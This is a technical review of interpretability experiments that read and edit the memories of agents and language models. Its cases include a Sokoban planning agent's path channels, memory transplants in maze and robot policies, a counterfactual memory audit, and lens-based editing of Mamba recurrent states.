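The table shows how well each probe predicted the future on hard levels and how often an edit based on it changed the agent's action as intended.

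| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of future box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's future steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case figure counts a success if any of the three alternative directions for a box worked without an obvious deadlock. Taufeeque and colleagues used it because they noticed that the agent tended to ignore edits that would have got a box stuck, for example against a wall. This reasonably allows for bad instructions, but it also gives each edit three chances to succeed. Three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time, and three with a 7.1% chance each would do so 20% of the time. The jump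 from the average to the best case is therefore weak evidence that the agent was avoiding deadlocks, and the average is the safer measure of how well a single edit works.

In the row for the agent's steps, the probe predicts well, but editing along its direction rarely changes what the agent does. The probe for the next box predicts slightly better, but editing along its direction has even less effect. If researchers had only trained probes, they would have concluded that the network uses all of these facts to plan.

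One likely reason is that most of the agent's steps follow from its plan for the boxes. If the network first decides where the boxes should go and then works out how to get behind them, its memory will contain an accurate record of the agent's path. But changing that record doesn't change the box plan, which can still determine the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues found support for this in specially built levels. Edits to the agent's path decided which way it went when two paths were equally good, but edits to the box plan guided it better when many routes were open.

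This also helps explain why the 7.1% is so far below the success rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues achieved by editing the agent's path. In their levels, the agent had to choose between two ways of walking to the boxes, so the edits bore directly on its decision. They also edited several squares and kept editing them. As with the robot and the drawer, the effect depends on the current decision, so a single percentage can't describe how much a network uses a stored fact in general.

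### Why the agent goes back to a better plan

If the agent has two equally good options, an edit can lock it into one. But if the edit makes it follow a worse plan, the agent usually finds a better one once the editing stops. In one nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used edits to set the box's direction for four steps, and the agent followed it. On the fifth step, without the edit, the agent found a shorter route and took it.

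They suggest that this may happen because they edited only the square where the box or agent currently stood. The neighbouring squares still held parts of the old plan, which contradicted the new arrow. Another possible explanation is that the network uses the visible board to correct a bad plan in its memory. At every move, it receives an image showing where all the boxes, walls and targets are, and runs its layers three more times.

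The DRC agent thus seems to both recall its plan and keep recomputing it, so an edit that soon fades may still have changed something the agent uses.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on the internal activations of a memoryless ResNet and obtained an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the DRC agent's. The probe could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. Bush and colleagues also steered a different ResNet with probe vectors, most successfully in its first layer. So a network can contain a long plan and act on it without remembering anything between moves, because it can construct the same plan again each time.

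In the ResNet, the plan improved from layer to layer but not from one move to the next. In the DRC agent, it improved during thinking steps, which suggests that the agent builds on its earlier planning at each move. The DRC agent also solved 77% of medium-difficulty levels, against 59% for the ResNet, with less than half as many parameters. But the two networks differ in other ways, so memory may not explain the whole gap. A better test is to remove the stored plan from the DRC agent and leave the board in view.

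### Future moves in individual channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran that test on the network from the 2024 study. They first found a simpler way to read the plan. Each of the 32 hidden values in a layer exists at every square, so it forms a map of the board, called a channel. They inspected all 96 channels across the three layers and found that many store future moves directly, so no probe is needed to read them. For example, a channel for "right" is strongly active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

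They counted 20 channels for box movements, 10 for agent movements and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, some hold the next action or the positions of objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

They then prevented chosen channels from carrying a plan forward by setting each channel's previous value to zero and recomputing it from the previous observation alone. The channel could still hold what the network can work out from one image, but not a plan built over many steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels that the agent solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because disrupting more channels might do more damage, the researchers also tried a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%. The agent therefore depends on its stored plan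 for many levels, even though the game doesn't require memory.

The hidden state mattered more than the cell state. When the researchers replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every step, performance fell by 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the agent solved no levels.

Short-term channels hold moves for roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels hold moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network plan for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times. If the first box will go right and the second down, a long-term channel can store "down" while a short-term channel holds "right". Once the first box has moved, the network transfers "down" to the short-term channel.

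### How the network extends a plan

Because the plan is stored in individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could read part of the planning method from the kernels that connect those channels. In a simplified example with a single row of squares, a box is on square 2 and its target is square 6. The network first activates the "right" channel at the box and at square 5, next to the target. One kernel then copies the activity forward from square 2 to square 3, and another copies it backward from square 5 to square 4. The two segments now form a complete route, in which the box is pushed right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5.

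Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn a corner. These kernels are weaker, so the network tends to extend a route straight ahead until something blocks it. At a wall, the activity becomes negative. The kernels that extended the route then carry this negative activity back along it and erase it, so an alternative can replace it. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one remains.

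Several interventions support this account. To test the labels, the researchers changed channel values to make the agent take a different action. Edits to the box-movement channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with at most 82.5% for the earlier box probe. For the agent-movement channels, the success rate was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. The agent's stored path therefore influences its actions more than the probe suggested. The researchers think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The highest success rate, 99.7%, came from channels that hold only the next action, but these feed almost directly into the output, so that result shows little about planning.

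To test how the network abandons a route, they looked at a level in which it first explores a dead end. When they changed the negative values at the wall to positive ones, the network tried to draw its route straight through the wall. They repeated this on moves from 512 levels, in cases where a stretch of the plan had just faded next to a negative square. The edit prevented the fading 85% of the time in the long-term channels but only 49% of the time in the short-term channels, possibly because negative values there have other functions too.

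The most revealing experiment changed the agent's initial hidden state. In one level, a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. The shorter route normally has an advantage because the network extends routes at a limited speed and so completes it sooner. The researchers wrote both routes into the initial hidden state, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose activity arrived more strongly. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one. The board was the same each time, so no test that changed only the input could have separated a preference for short routes from a preference for routes that connect early. The result matches the prediction from the kernels, though it comes from only one level.

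The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four other networks that they trained from different random starting points. They still can't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan.

### Does the agent search?

The studies agree that the agent stores a plan and acts on it, but they disagree about whether it finds that plan by searching, that is, by comparing possible plans and choosing the best.

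Bush and colleagues argue that it does. As the decoded arrows changed from tick to tick, they saw routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In some levels, the agent first planned an obvious route that couldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. They also varied the length of the corridor in levels with a blocked-corridor trap. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if the agent had to extend a route back through the corridor before detecting the problem.

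In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in this sense. They saw it revise its plans but found no sign that it held several at once. They also looked for a stored value for each plan, which the agent would need to compare them, and didn't find one. The number of thinking steps a level required was only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They acknowledged that the agent might be searching with rules of thumb they hadn't tested.

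The later study, which shares some authors with the earlier one, revises this account. Taufeeque and colleagues now describe competing routes that are active at the same time, a way of abandoning bad ones, and a mechanism that selects the route to follow. They suggest that how strongly a route is active works somewhat like an estimate of its value. On this basis, they call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

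The evidence that the agent searches is now considerably stronger than in 2024, at least if search means building several partial routes and discarding those that fail. The evidence that it compares plans by their results is weaker. In the experiment with the edited starting memory, it chose a 13-square route over a 7-square one, although every extra step reduces its reward. It seems to favour whichever workable route connects first or most strongly, which is usually a short one in ordinary levels.

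## Giving an agent the memory of a different past

In most of the Sokoban experiments, researchers designed the new memory contents themselves, which risks putting the agent in a state it would never reach on its own. They can reduce this risk by copying an entire memory from another episode, since the agent's ordinary processing produced every value in it. If the agent then acts on facts that were true only in the other episode, those facts must have come from the copied memory.

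### Skipping the search in a maze

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, tried this with an agent that explores mazes. Each maze is a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles on about 30% of its cells. The agent sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it, so it has to search for the goal. When it reaches the goal, it goes back to the start with its memory intact and tries the same maze again. The agent is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is simpler than an LSTM and has a hidden state but no separate cell state. Training favoured agents whose last route through a maze was short, so remembering what earlier attempts had found helped.

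Agents that start with an empty memory most often take about 250 steps to settle on a good route. They then repeat that route, and their hidden state follows a closed loop. When Li and colleagues started an agent's episode with a hidden state taken from such a loop, the most common settling time fell to about 50 steps.

The researchers also looked for the part of the hidden state that carried the memory. They used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of two sets of measurements that vary together most closely. Applied to the hidden states and the shapes of the routes, it ranked directions in the hidden state by how closely they tracked the route. The researchers then replaced the values along some directions of the copied state with random ones.

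| Hidden state at the start | Most common settling time |
|---|---|
| Empty | about 250 steps |
| Complete copy | about 50 steps |
| Copy with only the top-ranked directions kept | about 50 steps |
| Copy with only the top-ranked directions randomised | about 250 steps |

The last two rows serve as controls for each other. Random values can disrupt a network, but general damage is unlikely to explain the slow times in the last row, because the agents in the row above received random values in most of their hidden state and were as fast as with a complete copy. The top-ranked directions therefore seem to carry what the agent needs.

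The paper doesn't report a test with a state from a different maze. Such a state might also have saved some time, for example by making the agent move more purposefully. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing this particular maze. The result also comes from only one type of agent, and the figures are the peaks of histograms, not averages.

Two other experiments in the paper help explain why a copied memory can have a lasting effect. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the hidden state of an agent that had settled into a loop, it soon returned to the same loop. They also started the network from 100,000 random hidden states and fed each the same repeating sequence of observations for 1,000 steps. Most of these runs settled into stable loops, but in most of those loops the network's actions didn't fit the observations. So the network can settle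 into different behaviour on the same inputs, depending on its starting hidden state. The effect of a small disturbance fades because the agent stays near its old loop, whereas a transplanted memory can move it to another one. An experimenter who only added noise might wrongly conclude that the memory hardly matters.

An earlier experiment gave one agent's memory to a different agent. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to reach a given point in a building while sensing only their own movement. They then gave a robot's final memory to a fresh agent, which made the same trip by a more direct route. The memory must therefore have contained information about the layout. However, the fresh agent had been trained to use such memories. Like a probe, the experiment showed that the information was present, but not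 that the first robot would have used it in the same way. Copying a state back into the network that produced it avoids this problem.

### Going to the donor's key

A transplant gives stronger evidence if the donor's memory should send the recipient to a specific wrong place. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, tested this with a small transformer that has two kinds of memory. A buffer holds up to 32 recent steps as a KV cache, and a summary of four vectors (1,024 numbers in total) covers everything earlier. When the buffer is full, the network writes a new summary from the old summary and the buffer, then clears the buffer. Just after that, the summary contains almost everything the agent retains about its past, so it is the obvious place to intervene.

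In one task, the agent searches a dark 8 × 8 room for a key and then a door. It sees only its own position, whether it has the key, and how much time has passed. The key and door stay in the same places across attempts. About halfway through the 500-step task, Wang and colleagues replaced each agent's summary with one from an agent in a different room. On the next attempt, the recipients visited the location of the donor's key far more often than agents that kept their own summary or had it cleared.

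Any serious damage to the memory could have slowed the agents, but it wouldn't have sent them to the donor's key in particular. The recipients also got through fewer doors in the rest of the task than agents whose summary had been cleared.

In another task, CountRecall, the agent watches a stream of 104 cards from four categories and repeatedly reports how many cards of a given category have appeared. After a transplant, it gave the counts implied by the donor's summary. At the next rewrite, its answers moved away from the donor's counts but only partly towards the true ones, because the early cards never appear again.

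Wang and colleagues also cleared the summary at every rewrite. On CountRecall, the agent then scored well below a version trained from the start without a carried summary, which answered 68% of queries correctly. The agent trained with a summary evidently hadn't learned to do the task without one. Clearing a memory therefore measures how much a particular agent relies on it, which can be more than the task requires.

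A similar mismatch arises without editing if the world changes while the memory stays the same. When the researchers moved the agent to a new room layout every 500 steps, it completed a door in 34% of the later layouts. The version without a carried summary did so in 72%, although it couldn't remember the route and repeat its success. This suggests that memories of the old room misdirected the search, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the memory was responsible.

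### An audit for robots that remember

*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) introduces a stricter test for robots, the Counterfactual Memory Audit. In its main example, Put Back, a robot has moved a block and must later return it to its original tray. By then all the candidate trays are empty, so the camera image doesn't show which one is right. Two histories in which the block started in different trays can therefore form a matched-present pair.

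The audit has four steps:

1. The researchers create two histories using the task's normal movements, and the robot's control network, called its policy, builds a memory from each.
2. They bring both histories to the same present and check that every input except the memory is identical. This includes the images, joint positions, instruction, recent actions and clocks. They discard any pair that fails the check.
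3. They query the policy once with each memory. The policy's output is partly random, so they use the same random seed both times.
4. They save the two action sequences and score each one twice, once as if the first tray were correct and once as if the second were.

The rules for including a pair don't depend on what the robot does, so the researchers can't drop pairs with inconvenient results.

### From a changed action to a reliable choice

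The first of the audit's four tests checks whether the memory changes the action, and the other three check whether the change is correct. Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the action sequences that the policy produces with the memories of history 0 and history 1.

**Sensitivity** is how much the action changes when the memory changes:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\,[\,d(A_0, A_1)\,]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs and random seeds, and $d$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two sequences.

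**Correct choice** is whether each memory leads the robot to the right target. Let $Y_w(A)$ be +1 if action $A$ heads for the target that is correct after history $w$, −1 if it heads for the other target, and 0 if the direction is unclear. Then

$$F = \mathbb{E}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,Y_0(A_0) + Y_1(A_1)\,]$$

$F$ equals the share of correct choices minus the share of wrong ones. A robot that ignores its memory and always picks the same target is right exactly half the time, because each pair contains one history for each target, so its $F$ is 0.

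**Physical value** is how much the right memory helps compared with the wrong one. If $V_w(A)$ is the progress that action $A$ makes towards the correct target for history $w$, then

$$U = \mathbb{E}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,V_0(A_0) - V_0(A_1) + V_1(A_1) - V_1(A_0)\,]$$

**Reliability** is the share of pairs in which the robot chooses correctly with both memories and under every random seed tested.

An invented example shows why one number isn't enough. Suppose a block lies midway between a left and a right target, and the action is a single number that sets how far the block moves. Progress towards one target counts as negative progress towards the other.

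| Robot | Movement with the "left" memory | Movement with the "right" memory | $S$ | $F$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.3 left | 0.3 right | 0.6 | +1 | +0.6 |
| Q | 0.7 left | 0.1 left | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| R | 0.3 right | 0.3 left | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |

Robot P uses its memory correctly, robot Q goes left whatever it remembers, and robot R always goes the wrong way. Changing their memories changes their actions by the same amount, so a test that measured only this change couldn't distinguish them. Physical value separates R from the others but gives P and Q the same score, because Q moves less far left when it should go right. Only the measure of choice shows that Q never changes its target.

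Policies produce continuous numbers, and almost any change in a memory will alter them slightly. A changed action therefore shows that the memory is connected to the output. We can conclude that the memory guides the choice only if the action changes in the right direction and by enough to reach a different target.

### What the audit found in two tasks

Zhang and colleagues applied the audit to Mem-0, an existing robot policy. Its memory is a bank of up to 30 recent observations and one older observation, called the anchor. Besides Put Back, they tested Swap, in which the robot uses a third, empty tray to exchange two identical blocks. They examined a decision late in Swap, when the robot has lifted a block but hasn't yet chosen where to put it.

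| Measure | Put Back | Later Swap decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Average change in action ($S$) | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Correct choices | 72.9% | 50% |
| Correct minus wrong choices ($F$) | 0.529 | 0 |
| Physical value ($U$) | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

In Swap, the robot behaved like robot Q. In every pair, its action changed but it headed for the same tray with both memories. The average change in action was slightly larger than in Put Back, where the memory often affected which tray it chose.

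In Put Back, 72.9% of choices were correct, 20% were wrong and the rest were unclear. This is well above the 50% that a robot without memory could achieve, but the robot chose correctly every time in only 20 of the 64 pairs. That count also depends on how many times the researchers test each pair. Here they tested each pair six times, using two memories and three random seeds. If each decision independently had a 72.9% chance of being correct, the robot would be right every time in only about 10 pairs, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in certain pairs.

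The robot's errors were concentrated at one location. It chose correctly 86.5–97.9% of the time when the block came from one of three targets, but only 11.5% of the time when it came from the fourth. The overall accuracy suggests that the four targets appeared about equally often, in which case roughly half of the pairs included the difficult one. The robot seems to have a specific fault that an average would hide, rather than a generally unreliable memory. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the target's position separately, so they can't say whether the location itself causes the problem.

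The same policy completed all 20 ordinary Put Back episodes and 19 of 20 Swap episodes in a preliminary test. One possible explanation is that it corrects early mistakes by planning again as new observations arrive. Task success would then hide bad decisions, as Zhang and colleagues argue. Alternatively, the constructed histories may produce memories unlike those the robot builds when it acts for itself. The researchers couldn't exactly recreate the 24 Swap pairs in ordinary episodes, but they found the same type of decision in 86 of 96 episodes without any intervention. The robot chose correctly in 52 of these, wrongly in 12 and unclearly in 22. The complete failure in the constructed Swap pairs may therefore exaggerate how often the problem occurs in normal use.

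### Replacing a robot's memory during a task

The audit covers one decision, but a transplant can also show where the robot eventually goes. Zhang and colleagues let the robot carry out Put Back normally until a fixed rule triggered the intervention, then replaced its stored history and let it continue. They did this with Mem-0 and another policy, BridgeVLA++.

As a control, they first rebuilt each robot's own history. BridgeVLA++ succeeded in all 48 continuations and Mem-0 in 47 of 48, so the replacement procedure did little harm. In Mem-0's one failure, the robot chose the right target but didn't complete the movement.

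When the new history came from an episode with the opposite target, each policy failed in all 48 of its continuations, and the robot always headed for the donor episode's target. The 48 continuations aren't all independent, because they came from 24 pairs of episodes for BridgeVLA++ and only 12 for Mem-0.

This was close to replacing the entire memory state, so one would expect the robot to act like the donor unless its surroundings contradicted the copied history, and the empty trays did not. A false memory is harder to correct when the agent's current observations don't contradict it. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, could see the whole board and often recovered from a bad plan.

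In a separate group of Mem-0 episodes, robots with a cleared memory succeeded in 5 of 24 cases after early interventions and 6 of 24 after late ones, about as often as if they had guessed among four targets. Robots with the opposite history were more likely than these robots to move first towards the donor's target, by 58 percentage points after early interventions and 67 after late ones. The content of the new memory therefore affected what the robots did, beyond the disruption of losing the old one.

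### Why an unclear first movement can mislead

In the early interventions, the robot's first movements were all ambiguous under the audit's scoring and did not show which target it remembered. But all 24 continuations with each type of history later went to the target stored in that history. When the intervention came later, as the robot was grasping the block at the centre, 21 of the 24 first movements already pointed to the remembered target.

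The likely reason is that the robot must grasp the block first, and an efficient movement towards it is the same whichever tray the block will go to. The memory may already hold the target, but that information would not change the robot's movement until after the grasp. Testing whether a robot remembers a drawer while its camera shows a shelf has the same problem.

The discrepancy can be large, as it was for BridgeVLA++. In the constructed Put Back pairs, its actions changed with its memory, but all 96 outcomes were ambiguous and its physical value was almost zero. In the replacement test, the same policy went to the remembered target every time, although the constructed pairs alone might suggest that it doesn't use its memory to choose a target.

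Researchers therefore need to choose when to change the memory and how long to watch the robot afterwards. If they watch only briefly, they measure the decision before the robot can correct it, but they may stop before the decision has any visible effect. Watching for longer will catch late effects, but it mixes the effects of the original decision with those of everything the robot sees and does later.

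### Restoring 4,096 bytes

If memory loss causes a failure, restoring the right part of the memory should fix it. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Swap by clearing Mem-0's memory bank partway through an episode, letting the robot continue for 30 or 90 commands, and then restoring some or all of the lost memory. They ran the same 36 episodes under each condition.

| Treatment | Successful episodes |
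|---|---|
| No disturbance | 26 of 36 |
| Memory cleared, nothing restored | 6 of 36 |
| Memory cleared, original anchor restored | 20 of 36 |
| Memory cleared, whole bank rebuilt | 20 of 36 |

The anchor takes up 4,096 of the bank's nearly 127,000 bytes, so restoring about 3% of the memory recovered most of the lost success. The test's setup guaranteed that this would match a complete rebuild, so the result does not show that a small part of the memory can replace the rest. After the bank is cleared, the robot refills the 30 recent entries from what it now sees. It also saves a new anchor, which records the wrong scene because it comes from after the fault. By the time of the repair, only the anchor still differed from a complete rebuild. Restoring it therefore produced exactly the same bank, and the robot then made exactly the same movements.

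The anchor therefore held the information that the robot had lost and couldn't get back by looking around. Neither repair made the robot perform as well as the undisturbed one, though, perhaps because it couldn't undo some of what it had done before the repair.

*MemBodied* (Pala, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result from a different robot policy, which combines a recurrent state with a fixed record of the first scene. Adding that record raised success in Swap from 16% to 56%, but lowered it from 32% to 22% in a task that depends more on tracking progress. The paper compares two separately trained policies, so the record may also have changed what the rest of the network learned. Zhang and colleagues ruled this out in their own work by changing the memory of a single trained policy.

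### Physical robots

Zhang and colleagues also ran the audit on a real two-armed robot, after retraining Mem-0 for it. The robot performed Put Back and a task called Repick, in which it must select the object it saw being lifted earlier. Each task had eight pairs of histories and 32 runs.

The robot performed poorly, selecting the correct target in 6 of 32 Put Back runs and 8 of 32 Repick runs. More than half of the runs ended without a clear selection. When the robot completed a movement, it went to the wrong target in 5 of 9 Put Back runs and 5 of 10 Repick runs. No pair had a correct selection in all four runs.

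These numbers provide no good evidence that the robot's memory guided its choices, but they can't show much about why it might not have. A robot that usually fails to select anything may have a problem with its vision or movement as well as its memory. The random seed also changed its planned actions about nine times as much as the memory did (0.0674 against 0.0076 radians, averaged over the joints). Repeating a run with the same saved opening actions didn't always produce the same direction of movement, and the people operating the robot labelled the outcomes themselves. Researchers can hold everything but the memory constant in simulation, but on the physical robot they could do so only until it started to move.

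### When a wrong memory is better than none

In the Put Back and key-finding experiments, the donor's memory did more harm than an empty one, but this isn't always the case. In *MemJev*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model chooses the next subgoal, such as which cup to lift, and a separate policy carries it out. The first model has a recurrent state that covers the whole episode, and it also receives the last eight camera frames directly. Before every decision, Park and colleagues replaced this state with the one from the corresponding point in another episode of the same task.

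| Recurrent state | All 16 tasks | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 57.3% | 67.0% | 49.5% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| From another episode | 36.6% | 42.0% | 45.0% | 28.0% | 31.5% |
| Rebuilt from the last eight frames | 26.8% | 16.0% | 39.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% |

The columns on the right are groups of tasks. Counting tasks require the robot to repeat an action a certain number of times. A donor at the same point in the same task has often made similar progress, which could explain why its memory worked much better than an empty one. Many Reference tasks depend on details that differ between episodes, such as which object a demonstration showed. The donor's memory was hardly better than an empty one on the Reference tasks.

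The drop in success shows that the system uses information specific to the episode. But Park and colleagues report only whether the robot succeeded, not whether it chose the donor's target. Their swap is therefore weaker evidence about what the memory contains than the replacement test in Put Back, where the robot's destination showed which history it was following.

Their results also confirm that clearing a memory can exaggerate its importance. A version of the system trained without the recurrent state succeeded 38.2% of the time, while the normal version succeeded 26.8% of the time when its earlier history was removed. Some of the loss therefore came from removing history that the model had been trained to use.

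The same comparison is possible when an agent keeps its memory in files. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to save notes that it could reread after its earlier conversation had been removed. Blanking the notes lowered its success rate by 14.1 percentage points, while replacing them with notes from an unrelated task lowered it by 11.5. The second loss may be smaller because an agent can recognise from the text that a note is about something else. The robots in Put Back had no such clue, because the donor's history was a plausible past for the scene in front of them.

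## Reading and editing the recurrent state of Mamba language models

Copying a robot's whole memory shows which past the robot acts on, but not how the memory represents that past. Researchers have tried to read and replace individual concepts in the recurrent state of Mamba language models.

Researchers can intervene on a Mamba model in two places at each token: the residual stream, which belongs to that token alone, and the recurrent state of each layer (or block), which compresses the text so far. An edit to the residual stream changes what the higher blocks compute for that token and therefore what they write into their own states, which can affect later tokens. Only an edit to a block's state changes what the block has already stored. That edit stays in the block and can affect its output at every later token until it fades.

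### Early patching experiments

The first studies examined where Mamba recalls facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) ran a 2.8-billion-parameter model on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and then on the same prompt with Pelé's name. Copying the residual stream from the first run into the second restored the answer "basketball" when the copy was made in early and middle layers at the last token of the name, or in late layers at the last token of the prompt. Transformers show a similar pattern. The outputs of the state-space component mattered mainly at the end of the prompt, as attention outputs do in transformers. But these patches replaced only what a layer had read out of its state at one token and did not change the stored state.

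*Towards Universality* (2024) describes patching the state itself during induction, in which a model that has processed "A B" predicts "B" when "A" appears again. Replacing the state just before the second "A" lowered the score for "B" most in layer 17, less in layer 20 and hardly at all elsewhere. The information entered layer 17's state one token after "B". Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, also replaced hidden states with ones from other prompts, in a smaller model tested on identifying which of two people was receiving something.

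*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) blocked the flow of information from chosen tokens to the final token. Mamba-1 relied heavily on the final token, while Mamba-2 drew more evenly on the whole prompt. These experiments located important layers and tokens but didn't show which concepts the state held there.

### A lens for the recurrent state

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced for transformers in 2026, translates an internal activation into words without a trained classifier. It estimates which words the model would become more likely to produce, now or later, if the activation changed slightly. This effect depends on the text, so the lens averages it over many texts.

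Wang and Reid extended the lens to the recurrent states of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at block $\ell$ and token $t$, and let $Z(x)$ be the final block's residual stream, summed over the tokens of text $x$. The lens for block $\ell$ is the matrix

$$J_\ell = \underset{x,\,t}{\text{average}}\ \frac{\partial Z(x)}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

where the average runs over 1,000 Wikipedia passages and the tokens in them. A token can't affect earlier positions, so the derivative collects effects on the current token and later ones. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix and applies the model's own final steps, which turn the result into a score for every word. Each word also has its own direction in the activation, which the researcher can use for edits.

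The lens for the state has the same form, with the state $s_{\ell,t}$ in place of $h_{\ell,t}$. A state can affect the output through what the block reads from it now, or through what remains in it for later tokens. The readout-only version of the lens counts just the first route, while the full-path version counts both. Wang and Reid compute the full effect $g_t$ backwards from the end of the text:

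$$g_t = r_t + g_{t+1}A_{t+1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the effect through the current readout, and $A_{t+1}$ determines how much of the state carries over to the next step. Suppose the state is a single number that keeps 90% of its value at each step, and each readout has an effect of 1. At the third-to-last token, the readout-only lens gives 1, while the full-path lens gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

### Concepts that the residual stream doesn't show

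Wang and Reid tested the lenses on prompts that involve a known intermediate concept. For example, "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with" should lead to "Canada", and a model may think of Seattle on the way. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how high the lens ranks the intermediate concept in whichever block ranks it highest. These are the scores for Mamba-2, with the full-path lens for the state:

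| Task | Residual stream | State | Both combined | State with shuffled coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

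The state lens scores higher than the residual lens on all six families of tasks. The number of values in the state doesn't alone explain this, because shuffling them before applying the lens removes most of the signal (last column), although poetry scores are low throughout. The state lens also scored higher on five of six families in Mamba-1 and in one version of Mamba-3, and on four in another version of Mamba-3. Those counts use whichever state lens scored higher on each family, which slightly biases the comparison towards the state.

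The two readouts also differ over time. In one block of Mamba-2, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every block while the model read "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. This pattern didn't hold for a question that required the model to work out that emerald is the birthstone for May. There, "May" appeared late in the residual stream and never reached the state lens's top 100, although the model answered correctly.

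Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 names and places and counted how many earlier words appeared among each lens's top five in at least one block. Over the last quarter of the list, the state lens recovered an average of 7.5 words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2 and 5.9 in Mamba-3, while the residual lens recovered about one or fewer. These counts don't measure the models' memory capacity, because they depend on how many blocks the researchers read, and the models never had to recite the list. When the researchers read only a small sample of Mamba-1's blocks, its count was 0.3.

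### Why the raw state can look empty

A different way of reading the state gave almost the opposite result. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) took the final state of a small Mamba model after each sentence, averaged it along one dimension and trained a probe on the resulting vectors. The vectors for unrelated sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. When judging whether sentences were grammatical, the probe put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class. Probes on the layer's processed outputs did better.

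The way Mamba stores information may explain this. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, trained small Mamba models to recall pairs of symbols and worked out how they did it. In a simplified version without decay, each token adds a value $\hat{x}_\tau$ to the state under a key $B_\tau$, and the current token reads the state with a query $C_t$:

$$h_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} \hat{x}_\tau B_\tau^\top, \qquad h_t C_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} \hat{x}_\tau\,(B_\tau^\top C_t)$$

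When a query reads the state, the values whose keys match it contribute most. Koren and colleagues found no clear pattern in the raw state, but the stored pairs became visible when they projected it into vocabulary space using the model's weights. Wagh and Singh averaged the state, which amounts to reading it with the same query for every sentence, so the probe's failure doesn't show that the state was empty.

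### Three ways to replace a concept

To find out whether the model uses what the lens reads, Wang and Reid edited the state and the residual stream. Let $x$ be an activation, $a$ the direction for the original concept and $b$ the direction for its replacement, both of length 1. They compared three edits:

- Projection transfer moves the amount of $a$ in the activation over to $b$: $x + (x \cdot a)(b - a)$.
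- Sign-guarded steering uses the size of that amount and ignores its sign: $x + |x \cdot a|(b - a)$.
- Coordinate exchange swaps the amounts of $a$ and $b$.

Suppose $a$ stands for Canada, $b$ stands for Brazil, and the two directions are perpendicular. We write each activation as (amount of Canada, amount of Brazil).

| Edit | Result from (2, 1) | Result from (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection transfer | (0, 3) | (0, −1) |
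| Sign-guarded steering | (0, 3) | (−4, 3) |
| Coordinate exchange | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |

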